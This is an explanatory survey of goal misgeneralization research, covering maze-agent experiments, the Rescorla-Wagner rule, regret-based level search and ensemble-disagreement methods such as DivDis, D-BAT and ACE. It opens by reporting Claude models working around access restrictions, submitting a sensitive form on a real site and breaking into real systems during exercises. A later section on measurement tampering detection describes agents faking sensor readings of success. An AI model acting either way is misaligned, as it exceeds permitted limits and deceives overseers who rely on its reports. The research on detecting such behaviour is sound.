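Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. These would be goal misgeneralization if "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" had earned the same reward in training, and if the models could have respected the limits in the new situation. If graders had rewarded working around restrictions, the fault would lie in the reward, as it may have with InstructGPT. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the training tasks contained a restriction worth evading, and how the graders scored a model that evaded it. Tracing behavior back to training can be difficult even for the developer. In an earlier investigation of more serious incidents,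 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic looked for the origin of one model's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets were real, and found no single cause. The tendency appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that training did not reward it directly. The company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. It also regretted its earlier strong claims about what Claude had believed, because they relied solely on the model's own statements. The published evidence therefore doesn't settle whether any of these actions were goal misgeneralization.

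## How training history and training levels shape an agent's goal

Agents trained by reward resemble classifiers in at least two ways. They rely more on some cues than on others that predict the reward equally well, and a cue they already value can make a new one harder to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found both effects in agents they trained to reach one kind of object in a maze, or one kind and then another.

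Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls and a single object, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 on every other step. The object's colour and shape stayed the same throughout each 3-million-step stage of training, so the two cues were completely correlated. An agent that looked for anything red, anything cross-shaped or only red crosses would have earned the same reward.

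Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each red or black goal. They skipped blue second goals because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the image, so the results for blue should mirror those for red. This produced 96 two-stage agents and brought the total to 108.

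Each test maze contained two objects. A new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent, much like the strength scores for text properties, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

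1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This figure is an average over the 108 agents and another 190 that had a second, unrewarded object in their training mazes. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent. But because the scores come from each agent's own choices, they don't explain how its training produced those choices.

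### Shape, colour and the random seed

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as "red" or "cross" by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Among agents trained on a single goal, shape usually outweighed colour. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the walls were also black, so the colour did little to make an object stand out.

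Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied that result by training more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They therefore built simpler mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed.

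Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. Screens combine red and green to make yellow, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel went to the green line, while those relying on the red channel went to the gem. In mazes with a plain black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and a red line. Much of the apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore be a preference for one channel, and which channel an agent learns to prefer is arbitrary.

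Changing the seed occasionally produced much rarer behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so another run might change any one agent's result. Their averages over many agents are more reliable, but their finding about shape is limited to these objects, drawn in this way, and to a type of network that often favours shape.

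### Early goals persist and block later ones

Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal after the second stage. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses strongly valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. To check this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents whose training was the same except for that feature. The feature's score was much higher in the first group.

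If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order otherwise.

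Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a light, then presented the light and a tone together before the shock. The rats learned little about the tone, although it now predicted the shock as reliably as the light did. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions that some researchers have struggled to replicate blocking in rats, so the strength of the effect may depend on details of the experiment.

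The standard explanation is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. As Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, explains, older theories compared the outcome with the prediction from each cue separately. Rescorla and Wagner compared it with the combined prediction from all the cues present. The strength V of each cue then changes by

ΔV = r·(λ − ΣV),

where λ is the strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the summed strength of the cues present, and r is a learning rate, which is higher for more noticeable cues.

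Let λ = 1 and r = 0.2 for both the light and the tone. After 20 trials with the light alone, its strength is 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988. When the tone is added, the two cues split the remaining 0.012 equally, so the tone ends at about 0.006. If the animal had been trained with both cues from the start, each would have ended at 0.5. Blocking is weaker when the first phase is short. After three trials, the light has a strength of 0.488, and the tone can still reach 0.256. *The fate of redundant cues* likewise notes that the rule predicts the blocked cue gains nothing only if training on the other cue was complete.

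The table applies the rule to the mazes, treating each colour and shape as a cue. All cues have the same learning rate, and each stage continues until there is nothing left to learn.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red cross only** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Red diamond, then red cross** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Red cross, then red diamond** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
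| **Blue diamond, then red cross** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, red already has a strength of 0.5 when the crosses appear. Red and the cross split the remaining 0.5 equally, so red rises to 0.75 and the cross reaches only 0.25. The diamond keeps its 0.5 because it is absent in the second stage, and the rule changes only the strengths of cues that are present. This calculation produces persistence, blocking and an effect of order that appears only when the goals share a feature.

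The agents' training records fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents' reward never dropped because the new goal had a feature they already pursued, so they had little left to learn from. Gradient starvation is similar, except that the two cues compete within a single stage of training.

The resemblance exists because reinforcement learning borrowed from this research. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes temporal difference learning, a widely used method for estimating future reward, as an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner rule to continuous time. The paper also lists results that the Rescorla-Wagner rule fails to explain. For example, animals that have often encountered a cue without a reward are slower to learn later that the cue predicts one. A model of agents based on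 the rule could miss similar effects of training history.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young turned this idea into *latent policy gradients*, a five-step method for predicting an agent's choices from its training history. Policy gradient methods adjust an agent to increase its expected reward. Brown and Young simulate this process with ten hidden, or latent, numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights.

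1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
2. Let w be the ten latent numbers, and give each object the value v = φ·S·w. The matrix S determines how quickly the model learns each feature and how much learning one feature changes the value of another.
3. Turn the values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
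4. Simulate each stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps to increase the objective below. The next stage starts from the resulting w.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, the constant τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference.

For a maze that contains only the goal, the objective is

J = p + τ·h(p), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where v is the goal's value, p is the probability of reaching it, and h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The slope of J with respect to v is

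(1 − τv)·p·(1 − p),

so learning stops at v = 1/τ. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with λ = 1/τ and an extra factor p(1 − p) that changes only the speed. The fitted τ was 0.698, which puts the final value at 1.43 and the probability of reaching the goal at 81%.

The product S·Sᵀ contains the learning rate of each feature. The fitted rates were 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both plusses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Three of the four training shapes therefore outweigh every colour, but red and blue outweigh diamonds.

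These fitted numbers also reproduce the examples above. If all values start at zero and training runs to its end, the cross shape accounts for 67% of a red cross's value and the colour red for 33%. For a red diamond, the diamond shape accounts for only 44%. If the agent trains on red diamonds first and then on red crosses, the cross shape accounts for 25% of a red cross's value instead of 67%.

### How well the method predicts

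All agents share the same 57 fitted constants. Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler versions, measuring the mismatch between predicted and real choices by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The middle column gives results for training histories left out of the fitting. The last column gives results for a harder test, in which they fitted the constants to single-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage agents.

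| Model | Histories left out | Two-stage agents, from single-stage data |
|---|---|---|
| **Full model** | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| **Ignores the order of the stages** | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| **No influence of one feature on another** | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| **Uses only the last stage** | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| **Every outcome equally likely** | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last training stage alone predicts an agent's goal poorly, so earlier training clearly matters. Yet ignoring the order of the stages makes predictions surprisingly little worse. The Rescorla-Wagner rule may explain why. Under this rule, an agent trained on red diamonds and red crosses in alternation would end with an associative strength of 0.67 for red and 0.33 for the cross. These values are not far from the 0.75 and 0.25 that result from training on red diamonds first and then red crosses.

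The model picked the more frequent choice in 88% of the clear cases, or 79% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. The 79% is fairer to compare with the 89.73% for scores fitted to each agent's own choices, because both measure only how well we can predict which of two objects the agent prefers. Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Even when Brown and Young fitted feature values to each agent separately, the mismatch over all agents was 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the full model.

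All of this evidence comes from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The objects have a few clean features that the experimenters chose, and the method needs a list of them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whose training also has more stages and more varied goals. The result most likely to matter for language models is that early goals persist, but these experiments don't test whether that happens in them.

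### Levels that separate the goals

The extra 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a second object, which gave no reward. Such a distractor can separate cues that would otherwise always appear together. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. If all values start at zero and all features have the same learning rate, the model's first update raises the value of the cross shape twice as much as the value of red, because following red can also lead to the ring. Without the distractor, both values would rise equally.

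Designers who know the proxy can add such levels themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how training might find them when nobody knows the proxy. In their terms, these are distinguishing levels, the agent's counterpart of conflict examples. Their method relies on *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected reward in a level and what the agent's policy earns there. For a policy π in level θ,

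G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward. A mouse that goes to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret, because another policy would have reached the cheese.

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 of every 1,000 training levels, finding it earns 1 point, and time doesn't matter. The table compares three policies.

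| Policy | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any level | Average reward if the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always reaches the cheese** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Always goes to the corner** | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| **Seeks the cheese, fails 2% of the time** | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The corner-seeking mouse has a higher average reward than the slightly clumsy mouse with the right goal, but it also has a higher worst-case regret. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward may produce the corner-seeking policy, but no policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret ignores the cheese.

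Ordinary training also has few chances to correct the agent because distinguishing levels are rare. With 256 new levels per update, about 77% of updates would contain none. A program that searches for high-regret levels could draw 4,096 levels, find about four with the cheese away from the corner, and keep training the agent on those four. This restores the error signal that is missing when the proxy succeeds. Changing the outcome after a cue can similarly let animals resume learning about a blocked cue.

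### What the theorems assume

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that stops within ε of the best average reward can produce a proxy-seeking policy if the share of distinguishing levels among the training levels is at most ε. After deployment, such a policy can fall more than βC short of the best possible reward, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and C is the reward that the policy can lose in each of them. They also prove that any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret comes within ε of the best possible reward after deployment.

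The second result holds because a policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore loses at most ε in any single level. The deployment levels are a mixture of these levels, so its average loss is also at most ε. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

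The designers don't need to know the proxy, but the result depends on other assumptions.

- **The set of training levels covers deployment.** The search can protect only against situations that the level generator or simulator can produce.
- **The reward is correct in rare levels.** If the designers wrote a reward that fails when the cheese is in an odd place, the search may concentrate training on exactly those faulty cases.
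- **The agent can see the relevant facts.** Suppose cheese lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. No policy avoids regret in both cases, and the guarantee can then allow larger losses in other levels.
- **Training comes close to the minimum.** The theorem says how such a policy behaves, and real training may not find one. If the search finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound on the loss grows from ε to ε + η.

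Maximizing reward in the worst level fails when some levels are unsolvable. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns zero, so an adversary that looks for low reward can keep choosing such mazes. A search for high regret would not favor them, because no policy could do better and regret is therefore also zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the low-reward search in the maze with cheese in the corner, usually about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

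### Results in grid worlds

The experiments used three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ended the episode. The third was a version of keys and chests in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

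They compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture with two search methods. *Prioritized level replay* stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, and keeps the results with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could make many variants of a stored distinguishing level.

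Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization in the corner task and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the necessary share varies widely between tasks. In the corner task, both search methods produced the intended behaviour at 1%, and some versions did so at lower shares. The best version, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the highest possible reward in each level, produced the intended behaviour in all three tasks at every share above zero.

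Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the highest possible reward by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, but this information is rarely available. The practical alternative estimates regret by subtracting the agent's recent average in a level from the best result it has ever achieved there. This can badly underestimate regret. If an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, the estimate uses one chest as the maximum and comes out close to zero.

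In keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Its search favoured the wrong levels, and it apparently made the problem worse by producing more levels like them. In the corner task, some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

Longer training partly substituted for searching. In the dish task with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralization after 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since more training should bring the agent closer to the best average reward, where even a loss of 0.001 counts. With rarer levels, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training were still less effective than 200 million steps with most of the search methods. But searching roughly doubled the computing time for the same number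 of training steps, because estimating regret requires extra play.

Availability affected ordinary training here as it does in classifiers. In the main experiments with the dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed the five extra copies, even ordinary training usually led to the intended goal when only a small share of levels were distinguishing. The extra copies made goal misgeneralization much more likely under ordinary training but hardly affected how often the search chose distinguishing levels. Regret depends on what the agent fails to achieve, so the search can detect the failure no matter how easy the proxy is to see.

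Neither search method can select a distinguishing level that never appears. When the training mixture contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only in a version whose random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese. If neither the generator nor the changes can produce a distinguishing level, the training environment is ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and a policy that pursues the proxy can have zero regret on every available level.

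## Finding rival cues by training models to disagree

Retraining a model with several random seeds and comparing the results can show whether the training data allow more than one solution. This can work when the cues are about equally easy to learn, because chance then decides which one each network relies on. When one cue is much easier, every run learns it, and the models agree even on the inputs where all of them are wrong.

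Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored complicated banded cues when a simple linear one was available, tried ensembles on two kinds of data. In the first, every cue had five bands, and networks with different random starts relied on different cues. Each network scored only about 75% on new examples because the training set was small. Averaging five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and averaging ten by about 20%. In the second, a linear cue was informative for only half the examples, while every seven-band cue was always right. All the networks relied on the linear cue and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%, the most that the linear cue allows.

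In a related test where the linear cue was always right, Shah and colleagues changed the starting weights more drastically, making them ten times smaller or larger, but the networks still relied on that cue alone. Even a network that started out using only seven-band cues came to rely partly on the linear cue once the training data contained it.

Two groups proposed a similar remedy in 2022. Both train several predictors on the same labelled data and add a penalty that pushes the predictors' answers apart on new, unlabelled inputs. For example, if one predictor calls a cow on a beach a camel because of the sand, another can lower the penalty by responding to the animal instead. Someone then has to choose among the predictors, which takes far less information than training a new one.

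### DivDis: independent answers

The method that Lee and colleagues call DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, usually two. Each head f_i is a separate predictor, but all of them share the layers below. Training minimizes

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁·Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂·Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled data. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data,

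I = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b)·log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of inputs on which one head answers a and the other answers b. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to guess the other's. The last term keeps the overall mix of each head's answers p_i close to an expected mix p, such as the mix of labels in the training data. Without it, a head could achieve independence by giving the same answer to every unlabelled input.

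Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads statistically independent because disagreement alone doesn't require a second cue. If one head reverses every answer another head gives on the new inputs, the two disagree everywhere on those inputs but use the same cue. Their mutual information is as high as that of two heads that always agree.

To choose a head, the researchers rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, label the first few, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. One label was enough to choose a head for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A person can sometimes choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that influence each head. For one training image, the heat maps showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, although both gave the same answer.

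Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were perfectly correlated in the training photographs but not in the unlabelled ones. They measured each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, because neither had learned to rely on the bird. An earlier method, which makes the members respond differently to small changes in the training inputs, reached 33.4%.

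With 4 labelled examples from the new distribution, DivDis also did better than two other methods with 128. One added the labelled examples to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. DivDis needed few labels because it had already separated the cues, so it used the labels only to choose a head. But it also used unlabelled photographs that the other two methods did not, so the comparison does not show that DivDis needs less data overall.

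The original Waterbirds data contain a few exceptions to the correlation. When the experimenters tuned each method by average accuracy, without knowing which group each photograph belonged to, DivDis reached 81.0% on the worst group and Just Train Twice reached 62.5%. When they tuned by worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice was slightly ahead, with 86.7% against 85.6%. The 18.5-point gain without group labels is partly due to a weak baseline, because even ordinary training did better than 62.5% in later tests by Puli and colleagues. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% with either tuning method, which is below Puli and colleagues' results for ordinary training.

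### D-BAT: as much disagreement as possible

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. They call the method D-BAT, for "diversity-by-disagreement training". The first model learns in the ordinary way. The second minimizes its loss on the labelled data plus a constant α times a penalty for agreeing with the first. For an unlabelled photograph, the penalty is

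−log[p₁(cow)·p₂(camel) + p₁(camel)·p₂(cow)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is therefore lowest when they confidently give opposite answers.

Pagliardini and colleagues justify maximizing disagreement as preparation for the worst case. The right answers for the new inputs are unknown, but suppose some predictor that fits the training data also gets all of them right. The first model's loss on the new inputs is then at most its greatest disagreement with any predictor that fits the training data. The second model approximates the predictor that disagrees most, so its disagreement with the first model estimates how wrong the first could be.

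The method provably finds the other cue in a simple case where each input has only a colour and a shape, both binary, and both match the label in training. If the first model has learned colour and the unlabelled data include inputs where colour and shape differ, the second model learns shape. The simplicity of the inputs matters because an unlabelled input whose colour and shape match is identical to a training example, so the second model can't disagree about it without also getting the training example wrong. A large network can learn to answer differently on a new photograph of a cow on grass while still getting the training photographs right, because the new photograph is never identical to an old one.

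The table gives test accuracy on three tasks with complete correlation and on two natural datasets. The unlabelled images came from either the test distribution or a different source, such as another hospital or other types of object.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits with matching colours** | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
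| **Digit joined to clothing** | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| **Digit joined to a car or truck** | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| **Tumour detection in a new hospital** | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| **Waterbirds** | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

For coloured digits, the last column comes from an easier version of the task with only five digits, where ordinary training reached 27.1%. The second model can apparently learn about shapes from randomly coloured digits that never occur in the test. But pictures of frogs and cats helped much less than pictures of cars and trucks when the task was to tell cars from trucks. On photographs of household objects in a new style, D-BAT gave no clear improvement for a single model.

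The D-BAT figures are for whichever of the two models had the higher validation accuracy. When the cues are completely correlated in training, identifying that model requires labelled examples in which the cues conflict, so these results also depend on a few labels.

### When the cues rarely conflict

Both penalties assume that the cues conflict in a certain share of the new data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the *mix rate*.

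Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled photographs. Half show cows and half show camels, and half have grass in the background and half have sand. The animal and the background imply different answers on 100 of them, so the mix rate is 0.1. Two correct predictors, one for each cue, would disagree on those 100. DivDis pushes its heads towards independence, and independent predictors with balanced answers disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is 500 photographs. D-BAT pushes its models towards disagreeing on all 1,000. Both methods therefore reward disagreement on hundreds of photographs, such as those of cows on grass, where the two cues imply the same answer.

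The next table shows the penalty for the two correct predictors if each is 99% confident in every answer. The four rows use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a row. The last two rows are for ACE, the method Daniels and colleagues propose, with an assumed minimum mix rate of 10% or 50%.

| | Cues conflict on 100 | On 500 | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DivDis** | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
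| **D-BAT** | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| **ACE, minimum of 10%** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **ACE, minimum of 50%** | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two cues. The correct pair of predictors reaches the lowest possible DivDis penalty only if the cues are independent in the new data, and the lowest D-BAT penalty only if they always conflict. Even when the correct pair reaches the lowest penalty, training may find another pair that does equally well. Ordinary training also gives the correct pair the lowest possible penalty, because it doesn't penalize any pair that fits the labels.

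Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), who had developed neither method, found the same sensitivity earlier. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, they varied the mix rate on the images that join a digit to a car or truck. D-BAT worked best when the cues always conflicted, and DivDis worked best when they conflicted half the time. Moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered its accuracy by as much as 30 points, and changing the strength of the penalty did not make up for the loss.

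They also worked out what a mismatch does in a simple case, where inputs are points in a square and each cue is one coordinate. If the cues always conflict in the unlabelled data, a version of DivDis that trains its heads one at a time learns a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates equally, instead of learning the second coordinate. This happens because the diagonal boundary disagrees with the first head on exactly half of the points.

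### ACE: disagreement only where conflict is likely

ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") also trains two heads on the labelled data, but it makes them disagree only on the unlabelled inputs where they are already most likely to disagree. In the two-class version, training repeats these steps.

1. For each unlabelled photograph, multiply the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". Do the same with the answers exchanged.
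2. For each of these two kinds of conflict, select the k photographs with the highest products. The number k is the assumed minimum share of that kind of conflict times the number of photographs.
3. Treat the conflicting answers as labels for the selected photographs, and adjust both heads to give those answers more confidently. Ignore the other photographs.

The assumed minimum starts at zero and rises gradually during training, so the first selections contain only the likeliest conflicts.

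Suppose that for a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first head gives "cow" a probability of 55%, while the second gives "cow" 45% and "camel" 55%. The product for "cow, then camel" is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. For a cow on grass that both heads call a cow with 95% confidence, the product is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. ACE selects the beach photograph and trains the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel", so a small initial difference between the heads grows. It does not select the cow on grass unless k is too large.

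Confident answers also move each head's decision boundary away from dense groups of inputs and into the gaps between them. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favor human concepts over blends of two concepts, because they assume human concepts tend to have such gaps between them.

They compared the methods on six tasks with complete correlation, covering images, text and points in a plane, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. They used test labels to match each head to a cue, then scored each method by the average accuracy of its two heads on those cues. With an assumed minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common, possibly because it learns from only a tenth of the inputs even when all of them are informative. With a minimum of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did badly below that. DivDis was most accurate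 at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1.

The comparison may be somewhat unfavorable to the older methods. Daniels and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty by the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data. This approach suits ACE and needs no labels from the new distribution, but they acknowledge that it is less principled for DivDis and D-BAT. D-BAT also did badly on datasets where neither cue was much simpler than the other. Its first model then tends to learn a mixture of both, which leaves no clean second cue for the next model to learn.

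On the original Waterbirds data, which include a few birds on mismatched backgrounds, ACE with a minimum of 50% reached 70.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. The gap between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. ACE was clearly better at learning the background as a separate cue, with 90.7% accuracy against 72.9% for DivDis. D-BAT averaged only 60.2% at recognizing birds, but this rose to 89.6% when the experimenters trained its first model on background labels. This supports the explanation that D-BAT needs its first model to learn one cue cleanly.

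ACE still requires someone to guess the minimum mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of values and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. If the assumed minimum exceeds the true rate, the method has to force disagreement on inputs where the cues agree, and the loss should rise. The loss gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs. However, they set the cutoff for a noticeable rise using the true mix rates and the test results, so they haven't shown that it works on new data.

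### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in which the proxy is the instrument people use to check a system. In *measurement tampering detection*, several sensors measure whether an AI agent has achieved a good outcome. The sensors are always right in a trusted set of examples, but in a harder, untrusted set the agent may have tampered with them so that they all indicate success even though the outcome was bad. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones.

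"The outcome was good" and "all the sensors report success" are completely correlated in the trusted data. In the untrusted data, they conflict only when the sensors report success but the outcome is bad, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE to look for only this kind of conflict. It also lets them choose between the heads without extra labels, by keeping the one that predicts "bad" when the two disagree.

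The experiments used two benchmark datasets, Diamond in a Vault and a set of generated stories, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how often a detector gives a real success a higher score than a fake one. Random guessing would do so half the time, for a result of 0.5. The best existing method reached 0.985 on the first dataset and 0.961 on the second. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first. On the second, ACE did worse than the best method but clearly beat two simple baselines, one of which trained a detector on the trusted data alone. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

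The best method detects failed tampering, which leaves some sensors reporting success and others failure. ACE doesn't use the individual sensors, so it might be more useful against an agent skilled enough never to produce these mixed readings, but the tests didn't include one. The tests also favored ACE because about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, which matched the assumed minimum.

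### Disagreement on ImageNet without new data

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need a separate set of unlabelled inputs in which the correlation breaks. For a large and varied collection such as ImageNet, it is hard even to say what such a set would contain. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, instead make models disagree on difficult examples from the training data. They use D-BAT's penalty and give training example n the weight

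w_n = ℓ_n / (average ℓ)²,

where ℓ_n is the ensemble's loss on that example and the average runs over the current batch. If the average loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Early in training, when all losses might be ten times as large, the same two examples would get weights of only 0.8 and 0.04. The models therefore start to disagree strongly only once they have learned something.

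Each step compares only one random pair of models, and training changes only the last two layers of a pretrained network. Both choices save computation, which made it practical to train 50 models. On ImageNet-R, a test set of images in unusual styles, the averaged predictions of the 50 reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for a single model and 48.5% for 50 ordinary models with varied training settings. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the averaged predictions reached 50.6%, compared with 37.9% for the single model and 42.5% for the 50 ordinary models.

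Rubinstein and colleagues used test labels to pick the best of five models from each method. The best model from ordinary training with varied settings was at least as good as the best from any disagreement method. On ImageNet-R, it scored 45.4%, compared with 44.3% for D-BAT and 40.8% for DivDis. If one model in an ensemble had relied on a much better cue, picking that model should have helped too. The gain from averaging therefore seems to come from combining many partly different models, not from one model with the right cue.

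The number of different answers the members give can also help detect unfamiliar images. A score based on this number separated ImageNet photographs from photographs in two collections of other objects slightly better than the usual measures of confidence. The ensemble used for this classified 82.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 85.4% for a single model. The members of the ensemble that best detected blurred or otherwise corrupted images disagreed so much that the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1%.

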